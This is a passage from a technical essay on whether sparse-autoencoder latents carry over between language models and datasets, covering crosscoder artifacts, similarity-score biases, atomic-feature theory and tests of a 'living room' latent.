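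For these pairs, they asked whether the decoder directions were arranged the same way in both models. Their main measure, SVCCA, averages the strongest correlations between combinations of numbers in one set of directions and combinations in the other. For one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. A second measure, which compares the distances between directions, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairing.

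Accidental matches are very unlikely to produce differences this large, but the scores are for a selected fifth of the latents as a group, so any particular pair could still be a poor match. The Gemma comparison used 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice. If each of the 16,384 latents in the other dictionary also fired on two random tokens, we would expect about three of them to share a token with it, each with a correlation of about 0.5. These accidental matches would probably pass the keyword filter too, since they fired on the same word.

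A missing match is also not good evidence that the second model lacks the feature. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, a latent had no match in about a quarter of the other dictionaries for the same layer. Only a higher rate of missing matches between two models suggests that the models differ.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents with related meanings. In the two smallest Pythia models, 24 pairs of latents for emotions had a similarity score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. In Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the score for 21 pairs for countries was 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). So some kinds of feature may have similar arrangements in one pair of models and not in another. The method needs models that divide text into the same tokens, so each of the main comparisons used two models from the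 same family, and the results are weak evidence about networks in general.

### Chance similarity

The shuffled scores in that comparison were higher for smaller groups of latents. For 228 pairs to do with time, the shuffled score was only 0.05. Similarity scores often have this problem, and it has affected a more ambitious claim. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even if one handles images and another handles text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that two biases account for much of the evidence.

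The first bias comes from width. Linear CKA, a common similarity score, compares the similarities among a set of inputs in one network with those in another. If the two representations were independent random numbers of equal variance, with d numbers for each of n inputs, the score would be about d/(n + d). That is 0.5 when d equals n, and 0.89 when d is eight times n, the upper end of the range in Gröger and colleagues' comparisons. Real activations vary less evenly, so the inflation is smaller, but wider networks still score as more alike than they are.

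Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which input in one network goes with which input in the other, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For measures with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is:

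$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

This adjustment can reverse a ranking. A pair of wide networks with a raw score of 0.5 and a τ of 0.4 gets an adjusted score of 0.17, while a pair of narrow networks with a raw score of 0.4 and a τ of 0.1 gets 0.33.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. That measure's chance level is only about 1% for 1,024 inputs, whatever the networks' width. As the language models became more able, they shared more nearest neighbours with the image models, but the distances between inputs did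 not become systematically more similar.

This result concerns whole representations, and Gröger and colleagues say it shows a lack of evidence for wider convergence but doesn't refute it. For kinds of feature, it suggests that the safest expectation is that latents in different models will group the same inputs together, though the latents' strengths and the angles between their directions may differ.

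Matching latents has a similar selection effect, since the best of 16,384 candidates will look like a good match even if none is related. The same remedy should work. A researcher can shuffle the pairing of documents between the two models, match the latents again, and see how good the best matches are. Each document has to stay whole, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other and Gröger and colleagues' guarantees don't hold if the shuffling breaks up such groups.

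### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on several models at once, so that nobody has to match latents afterwards. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each model has its own encoder and its own decoder directions, but all the models share one list of strengths. If Z holds the strengths for a set of inputs and D⁽ʲ⁾ holds model j's directions, the rebuilt activations of model j are:

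$$\widehat{A}^{(j)} = Z\,D^{(j)}$$

Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and uses the resulting latent activations to reconstruct the activations of every model. A later method, SPARC, also forces the same latents to be active for every model. According to *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), these methods align only the numbering of the latents, since each model still keeps its own version of every concept. This may be a drawback for engineers, who have to maintain a separate encoder and decoder for each model. But it doesn't count against the concepts being kinds, because viscosity also has to be determined separately for each fluid.

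A more serious worry is that joint training favors latents that both models share. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each of two models, and another reduces it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other. If the dictionary can use only one of them, it will use the first, which reduces the total loss by 1.2, even though the second better describes the model that has it. Because a joint dictionary describes both models' activations together, the absence of a latent from it is poor evidence that the latent isn't a real pattern in one model's activations.

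Minder and colleagues study crosscoders, which are joint dictionaries for two models. A crosscoder usually calculates each latent's strength from both models' activations, so the latent isn't a pattern in either model alone. To test whether the latent is real in one model, a researcher must first find a rule that uses only that model's activations and check that it fires on nearly the same inputs as the latent.

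### Latents that only look exclusive

Researchers often use crosscoders to compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat model that developers make from it by further training, or fine-tuning. Each latent has a direction for each model. If the direction for the base model has almost no length, the latent contributes nothing to rebuilding the base model's activations, and researchers had taken such latents to be concepts that fine-tuning introduced. Minder and colleagues score each latent by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

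$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A latent with the same length in the base and chat models scores 0.5, and one with zero length in the base model scores 1. Latents that score 0.9 or more get the label "chat-only".

In a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, a latent that appears to belong to only one model can represent something that both models have, partly because of shrinkage. If the training loss is the squared error plus a penalty of 2 for each unit that a latent contributes, the best contribution is 1 less than the true one, and a true contribution below 1 becomes zero. For example, if a concept contributes 4 to the chat model's activations and 0.9 to the base model's, the crosscoder learns contributions of 3 and 0. The latent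 scores 1, although the base model has the concept at more than a fifth of the chat model's strength.

Shrinkage affects weak concepts, but a concept that is equally strong in both models can also be mislabelled. If the concept contributes 5 to each model, one shared latent receives a penalty on 5 + 5 = 10. Two latents, one with a direction only in the chat model and the other with a direction only in the base model, receive the same total penalty and give the same reconstruction, so nothing in the loss favours the shared latent. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. Counting active latents distinguishes the two cases, because the first has one and the second has two. Counting bits also distinguishes them if we record each latent separately. At our usual figures, an activation of the shared latent takes 19.4 bits, while the pair takes 38.8.

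Minder and colleagues detect both problems by finding the multiple of a latent's contribution that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's multiple to the chat model's, ν, is near 0 if the base model has nothing along the latent's direction when the latent fires, and near 1 if it has as much as the chat model. They count a chat-only label as false if ν is above 0.6. They compared an L1 crosscoder with one that uses a batch top-k rule, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of inputs.

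| Models compared | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | Batch top-k: labelled exclusive | Batch top-k: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after extra reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
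| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

At least half of the labels from the L1 crosscoders were therefore false, except for Llama 3.1 8B, where just under half were. The cutoff of 0.6 is also lenient. Minder and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it misses, and only 13 of the 3,176 L1 latents for Gemma 2 2B were below 0.2 on both. In the batch top-k crosscoder, 301 of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ were below 0.2 on both, but only 134 latents received the label. Comparing lengths can therefore also miss latents that are largely specific to the chat model.

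A latent wrongly classed as chat-only may still be real, since it may describe the chat model well and the mistake is only about the base model. However, Minder and colleagues found that the L1 latents most affected by these problems were also the hardest to label.

They then tested whether the latents matter to the chat model's behaviour by adding the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. For the first few tokens of a response, adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap between base and chat. In the batch top-k crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high Δ did no better than the rest, but ranking them by the ratios identified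 the ones that mattered.

Over whole responses, adding all the latents closed only 59% of the gap between the two models. Adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. The latents therefore miss much of what differs between the models, so a list of exclusive latents is an incomplete list of the differences.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell new features from old ones that fire on different inputs. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of one chat-only latent and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. Whether such a feature is exclusive to the chat model depends on how the researcher defines it. The two models share the feature if it is defined as a direction, but each may have its own if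 it is defined by when it fires.

Their ratio also relies on the base model representing the concept along the same direction as the chat model. This is often true, because the chat model starts out as a copy of the base model. But about 39% of the shared latents in the batch top-k crosscoder had directions in the two models with a cosine similarity below about 0.9. If fine-tuning moved a concept to a direction at right angles to the old one, the ratio could be near 0 even though both models have the concept.

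### Models with different architectures

There is no reason to expect two separately built models to share directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained crosscoders on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, open models from Meta and Alibaba. They reserved some latents for each model and fixed those latents' directions at zero in the other. The remaining latents could have directions in both. They found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism and a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

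Jiralerspong and Bricken set the lengths to zero in advance, so a length of zero is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the feature. They also chose how many latents to reserve, and if the models differ in fewer ways than that, shared concepts may fill the remaining reserved latents. They saw this in artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. Their crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually gave more false positives, some of them shared concepts. They think this suits safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. But every reserved latent needs a separate check to decide whether its feature is exclusive to one model.

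They checked this without the crosscoder, by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate a latent's direction, then steered each model with its version of the direction. A language model rated how similar the effects were, and latents with very different effects got the highest exclusivity score, 5. The reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder.

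Jiralerspong and Bricken regard a score of 5 as strong evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, but the map may just translate the feature's direction badly. In the running example, the activations have a variance of about 1 along any direction. A latent that fires on one vector in a thousand with a strength of 4 contributes only about 16 × 0.001 = 0.016 of that variance, so other features that overlap the direction almost entirely determine how the map translates it. If Qwen had a feature for American exceptionalism along some unrelated direction, the map could easily miss it.

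The label "exclusive" is also relative to the pair of models. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, the DeepSeek model had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The feature is exclusive to Qwen in the first comparison only because the other model was Llama.

### Searching the second model

Before saying that a second model lacks a feature, a researcher should look for it there with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a network's activations. The researcher runs the same text through both models and records where the latent fires in model A, then trains a linear probe on each layer of model B to predict those places and tests the probes on documents they didn't train on. Unlike a map between whole activation spaces, a probe only has to find one feature, which can lie along any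 direction. If the models use different tokens, the probes have to predict which sentences or passages contain an activation.

A probe can miss a feature that model B has because it was trained on too little text. A probe on a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 4,096 weights, but a latent that fires once per thousand tokens gives only 1,000 positive examples in a million tokens. The probe can then fit the training text almost perfectly and do badly on new text. The researcher should therefore train similar probes for a few equally rare features that both models are known to have. If those probes also fail, the search was too weak to show that model B lacks the feature.

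A successful probe can also mislead. The best of 32 probes, one per layer, will do better than a typical probe by luck, so the researcher should repeat the whole search with the documents shuffled, as Gröger and colleagues do. A probe may also learn to recognise only a few words, so it needs a random-weights baseline, as a dictionary does.

The net saving in bits also depends on the amount of text. Suppose the probe does as well on a million new tokens as the list of dosage units did earlier, saving about 7,550 bits in recording where A's latent fires. At 8 bits per weight, the probe takes about 32,800 bits to write down, so it gives a net saving only after about 4.3 million tokens.

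If a probe finds the feature in B, the researcher can edit the activations along the probe's direction to see whether B uses it. If no probe finds it, the conclusion should state what was searched, for example that no linear probe found the feature in any of B's 32 layers on 50 million tokens of news. B could still represent the feature in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

The researcher should test the feature in model A by intervention, whatever the search in model B finds. By steering Qwen's latent, Jiralerspong and Bricken could both increase and decrease how far the model censored sensitive topics and sided with the Chinese government. Strengthening Llama's latent for American exceptionalism made the model assert American superiority, but steering it the other way had no interpretable effect. The evidence that Llama ordinarily uses this latent is therefore weaker, and would be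 even if a thorough search showed that Qwen had nothing like it.

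## Features found with only one dataset

A researcher can also keep the network fixed and change the text. Suppose one dictionary, trained on a layer's activations for medical text, contains the dosage latent, and a second, trained on the same layer's activations for news, contains nothing like it. The description "found with only one dataset" covers three different situations.

### Missing concepts, crowded-out latents and failed labels

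Sometimes the concept is missing from the second dataset. English court rulings contain no Korean, so a Korean latent would serve no purpose in a dictionary trained on them.

In other cases the concept occurs in both datasets, but the second dictionary has no latent for it because other latents reduce the error more. A latent that fires on a fraction p of vectors with strength s lowers the average squared error by about ps². For the dosage latent this is about 0.016 on medical text, but only 0.00016 on news if dosages are a hundred times rarer there. Suppose the least useful latent in each dictionary lowers the error by 0.001. Training then keeps the dosage latent on medical text but not on news, even if the network represents dosages the same way in both.

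Finally, the label can fail. When run on the new text, the original latent may fire where the label gives no reason to expect it, or not fire where the label implies it should. The label "dosage units" failed this way on the recipes in the earlier example.

Only a failed label is evidence that a latent does not project. A latent's firing rule, direction and label can be used to make predictions about new text, but they don't imply anything about what another dictionary will contain. If a dictionary trained on news has no room for the dosage latent, predictions about news based on that latent may still all be correct. The latent can also shorten the record of the news activations, but because it fires a hundredth as often on news, this takes about 15 million tokens instead of the earlier 153,000.

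When the concept is missing, there is almost nothing to predict. A Korean latent that doesn't fire on English court rulings has made no mistakes, but a latent that never fires would do equally well. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) express this idea in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* as a theorem about hypotheses that depend on few features. Such a hypothesis should carry over to new data if the old and new data overlap enough on the features that matter or that the hypothesis uses, however much they differ otherwise. Court rulings and Korean news don't overlap on the feature that matters, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either success or failure. Aaronson and colleagues begin from Goodman's grue problem, but they assume that the world already comes divided into distinguished features, which is much of what Goodman wanted explained.

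A latent's absence from a second dictionary can still be a reason to doubt it. If dosages were as common in the news text as in the medical text, rarity would not explain why the dictionary trained on news had no dosage latent. The medical latent might then be a combination of features that occur together only in medical text. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a similar mistake in classifiers. If two factors always occur together in the training data, a classifier can do well by tracking the wrong one, and it fails when one occurs without the other. Similarly, a latent trained on text in which nearly every abbreviation after a number is a unit of dose might fire on any abbreviation after a number, including those in oven temperatures.

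### The refusal direction

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used 400 million from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers wanted to know how well each dictionary could describe the "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones.

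The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction as well as the chat dictionary did with one. The chat latent fired mainly at the end of harmful requests, whereas the closest latent in the Pile dictionary seemed to fire on references to harm in general, including words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful requests, so a latent for such requests would have done little to reduce the training loss. If so, the Pile dictionary lacks a refusal latent because other latents took the limited places, and its absence doesn't show whether the latent is projectible.

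Their overall measurements support the same reading. The chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance on chat and 74% on the Pile, and the Pile dictionary explained 81% on the Pile and 75% on chat. Each vector has 896 numbers, so under the assumptions used earlier for whole dictionaries, the chat dictionary describes a chat vector in about 480 fewer bits than the Pile dictionary does. For a Pile vector, the Pile dictionary uses about 330 fewer bits. Each dictionary describes its own kind of text better but still explains about three quarters of the variance on the other kind, so many of its latents must carry over.

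With only one dictionary per dataset, some of the difference could come from the random seed, as it did for Paulo and Belrose. But Kissane and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the base model behind the chat model, and the base-model dictionary trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile, which makes chance a less likely explanation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* has since reported that different kinds of refusal have directions that are not geometrically identical, so a dictionary could represent refusal well with several latents and still reconstruct one average direction poorly.

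Some training text may also be foreign to the model. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposed that such text might make dictionaries unstable, and tested this with pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. Some pairs were trained on text the model had generated, and others on collections of instructions, which the Pythia models had not been trained to follow. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched between seeds with self-generated text, compared with 22% for two of the instruction collections and 13% for the third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, the figures were all about 71%, except for FLAN, at 61%.

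However, across five other models, dictionaries trained on the Pile always had more matches between seeds than those trained on self-generated text, though the differences were often small. The evidence therefore suggests caution about latents found only with text unlike anything the model has learned to handle, but not about latents found only with one ordinary corpus such as the Pile.

Cho and colleagues also counted what they call fake features, latents that fire on more than a tenth of a sample of random token sequences. This is a crude test for failed labels, because a latent that fires on random tokens may still fit its label. A latent labelled "Korean" should rarely fire on them, but one labelled "garbled text" should fire on them constantly.

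A latent missing from the second dictionary might also have appeared with more of the same text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds, across three language models and four types of autoencoder, that the match between individual latents in separate runs keeps improving substantially with more activations. Measures of how well a dictionary functions don't improve in the same way, so good reconstruction doesn't show that training has gone on long enough for the latents to settle.

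### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation of why dictionaries trained on different data differ in some latents and share others. They start from one postulate, a precise form of the common idea that networks represent concepts as directions. For every input x, the network's vector f(x) is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M:

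$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

The strengths z_i(x) are zero or positive. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. If a vector had two different descriptions with K directions each, subtracting one from the other would give a combination that cancels out, so each vector has only one such description.

Peng and colleagues call the directions and their strengths atomic features because, by their first theorem, no other dictionary is both as small and as sparse. Suppose that the inputs include every combination of K of the M features, with strengths that vary freely. Any well-behaved dictionary that describes every vector exactly must then use at least K entries on some input. If it has M entries and uses at most K at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than M entries, it must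 use at least 2K on some input.

In one example, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. Using a single word for the pair, "sidewalktree", would save a word each time. But describing a tree standing alone would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and another to cancel the sidewalk, instead of just "tree".

The theorem requires those lone trees. It doesn't cover the network that draws animals, because all giraffes there have the same fifty attribute values and the strengths don't vary freely. It probably doesn't cover a real network either. With 131,072 features and 64 active at a time, there are about 2⁷⁹² combinations, and many of them can't occur, such as text that is both entirely Korean and entirely English. The theorem covers more rival dictionaries than the uniqueness result of Song and colleagues, but it also requires exact reconstruction.

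What matters most for datasets is the second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. It concerns a dictionary that is too small to hold every atom and that someone has trained on a particular body of text. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all atoms except the m most common. If the dictionary has m entries, uses the right number at a time and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, it recovers every atom for which

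$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The text must also separate the atoms, meaning that no atom always occurs with another. A third theorem relaxes this condition for families in which a parent is active whenever one of its children is. For these families, a large enough dictionary has latents that fire in the right places for both parent and child, although the latents' directions may be mixtures.

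Three predictions follow. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one trained on the same data. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the atoms that are common in both datasets. A parent latent that disappears as a dictionary grows should eventually come back.

### Testing the three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that a search engine can compare texts. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The team embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages from 13 datasets, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and compared the dictionaries using the usual matching threshold of 0.7.

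| Latents in dictionary | Larger dictionaries to match | Matched in all of them, Gemini | Matched in all of them, Nemotron | Matched by a second seed at the same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries therefore had a match at every larger size. For Gemini, this is not far below the 87% that matched when only the seed changed, so growth alone seems to remove fairly few latents. This counts against the idea that every broad latent splits into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. But the result depends on sparsity. These dictionaries used 32 latents at a time, and when Peng and colleagues allowed 128, the figure fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

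To test the effect of data, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text: the full set, the datasets built from Wikipedia, those not built from it, and two random halves of the datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections. As a baseline, they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%.

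The range is hard to interpret because only two of the pairs share no datasets (Wikipedia with non-Wikipedia, and one random half with the other). The dictionaries also had different seeds, and there was no second-seed comparison at this size. At the neighbouring sizes in the table, 87% and 54.5% of latents matched between seeds, so 59% might be close to what a new seed alone would produce, while 26% probably reflects the data as well. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate two directions that have nearly equal variance.

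For pairs of collections with no datasets in common, Peng and colleagues measured how often each latent was strongly active in both. A randomly chosen matched latent was more common in both collections than a randomly chosen unmatched one 84–93% of the time. We would expect this if training crowds out whatever is rare, but it could also happen because training learns common latents more accurately, whether or not they are atoms.

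The theory puts few limits on the amount of overlap. Suppose the j-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/j². T(m) is then proportional to about 1/m, so even with C equal to 1, the theorem guarantees recovery of only the 128 most common atoms in a dictionary of 16,384, under 1% of its entries. An overlap of 5% would also have been consistent with the theorem. Peng and colleagues say the guarantee is weak, and dictionaries recovered much more in their simulations. The experiments therefore fit the postulate but don't test it very severely.

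The third prediction was tested on the latent in each Gemini dictionary that best detected words beginning with "a". In the smallest dictionary, this latent fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 latents, the rates fell to 24% and 34%, because separate latents for "ab" and "ap" had absorbed the letter. With 131,072 latents, the rates were back to 95% and 93%. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use 128 latents at a time, so overly strict sparsity, rather than dictionary size, may have caused it.

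Small dictionaries also contained latents that mixed several concepts. One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, from the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. If someone labelled the mixed latent using only mathematics textbooks, "mathematical transformations" would fit that data but not a review of a Transformers film.

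Results from embedding models can show that sparse dictionaries for a large language system agree to some extent across sizes and data, but they are weaker evidence about models that generate text. Each of Peng and colleagues' vectors summarises a whole text, while a layer of a text generator has a vector for every token, which also has to carry grammar, position and whatever helps to predict the next word. The embedding is also the network's final output, so researchers can't test whether later layers use a feature by editing it and checking whether the next word changes. Nvidia had used the same 13 datasets to fine-tune its model, so the study didn't test the model on text from outside its training data. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions next on the layers of text generators.

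### Freezing the latent

A second dictionary mixes up all these effects, so it is better to test the original latent directly. The researcher keeps the latent's encoder weights, threshold, direction and label unchanged. If the dictionary keeps only the k strongest latents, the other latents have to stay fixed too, because they affect whether this one is among the k. The researcher then collects text from the new domain that contains the concept, runs the network on it, and compares where the latent fires with where it should fire according to its label.

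Something other than the latent, such as a person or a keyword search, has to find the text. Otherwise the latent determines which passages it is tested on. The sample also needs passages without the concept, including some that resemble it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against relying only on passages without the concept, because a latent that correctly ignores unfamiliar inputs may still detect its own concept badly. A latent that detects an unseen concept accurately may also cover only part of it.

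The researcher should also record how often the latent fired in the original domain, both with the concept and without it, and use those rates to predict how often it fires in the new domain. If the rates were refitted to the new domain, a label could appear to succeed only because of the refitting. The researcher can then calculate the saving in bits from these predictions as before, and a negative saving means that the label is misleading.

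### A latent for living rooms

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides a case to try this on. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. From a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, the researchers built a classifier using the eight whose average strength differed most between sentences with and without the phrase. It did badly on French translations.

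Some of the eight latents had nothing to do with living rooms, but they were not the main reason the classifier did poorly on the translations. One language model described each latent, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. "Mentions of living rooms" came first, and a latent for objects used in scientific experiments came last. Keeping only the top latent improved the classifier's score on the translations by just 0.024, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, so the living-room latent itself did not carry over.

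The classifier reads activations only at the last token of a sentence, so it can't detect whether the latent fired earlier. A full check would cover every token. The table uses invented counts to show possible results of such a check. In this example, the latent fired on 95% of the passages in the original English text that mention a living room and on 1% of the others. The researcher then takes 2,000 passages from each of three new sources.

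| New text | Passages mentioning a living room | Latent fires on these | Latent fires on the others | Bits without label | Bits with label and old rates | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English property listings | 1,000 | 930 | 20 | 1,996 | 518 | 1,478 |
| English tax rulings | 0 | none to test | 20 | 162 | 162 | 0 |
| French novels | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 337 | 4,233 | −3,896 |

The label would succeed on the property listings even if a dictionary trained on them had no such latent. The tax rulings don't test the label, which is why the saving there is exactly zero. The French novels do mention living rooms, and the label predicts about 950 activations, but the latent fires on only 40 of those passages. The label "mentions of living rooms" therefore fails for French, and it would be wrong to say that the latent picks out the concept of a living room regardless of language.

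The narrower label "the English phrase 'living room'" predicts that the latent will almost never fire on French, and it loses only 23 bits there. It still describes the latent well in English, where the latent can count as a real pattern despite its narrow scope. But if the latent fires only on that phrase, a search for the two words predicts its activations equally well, which makes the firing rule redundant, though not the direction.

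The verdict applies only to this latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers trained on the whole activation vector often generalized to altered text better than classifiers built from latents, so the network may represent living rooms in a way that this latent misses. Another latent might also do better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found latents in Gemma 2 that track whether a question is answerable across several domains, but the standard search method missed them.

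A researcher who adopts the narrower label after seeing the French results has to test it again on new English text, including sentences such as "there was room for every living thing". The researcher used the French passages to choose the label, so those passages can't also confirm it.
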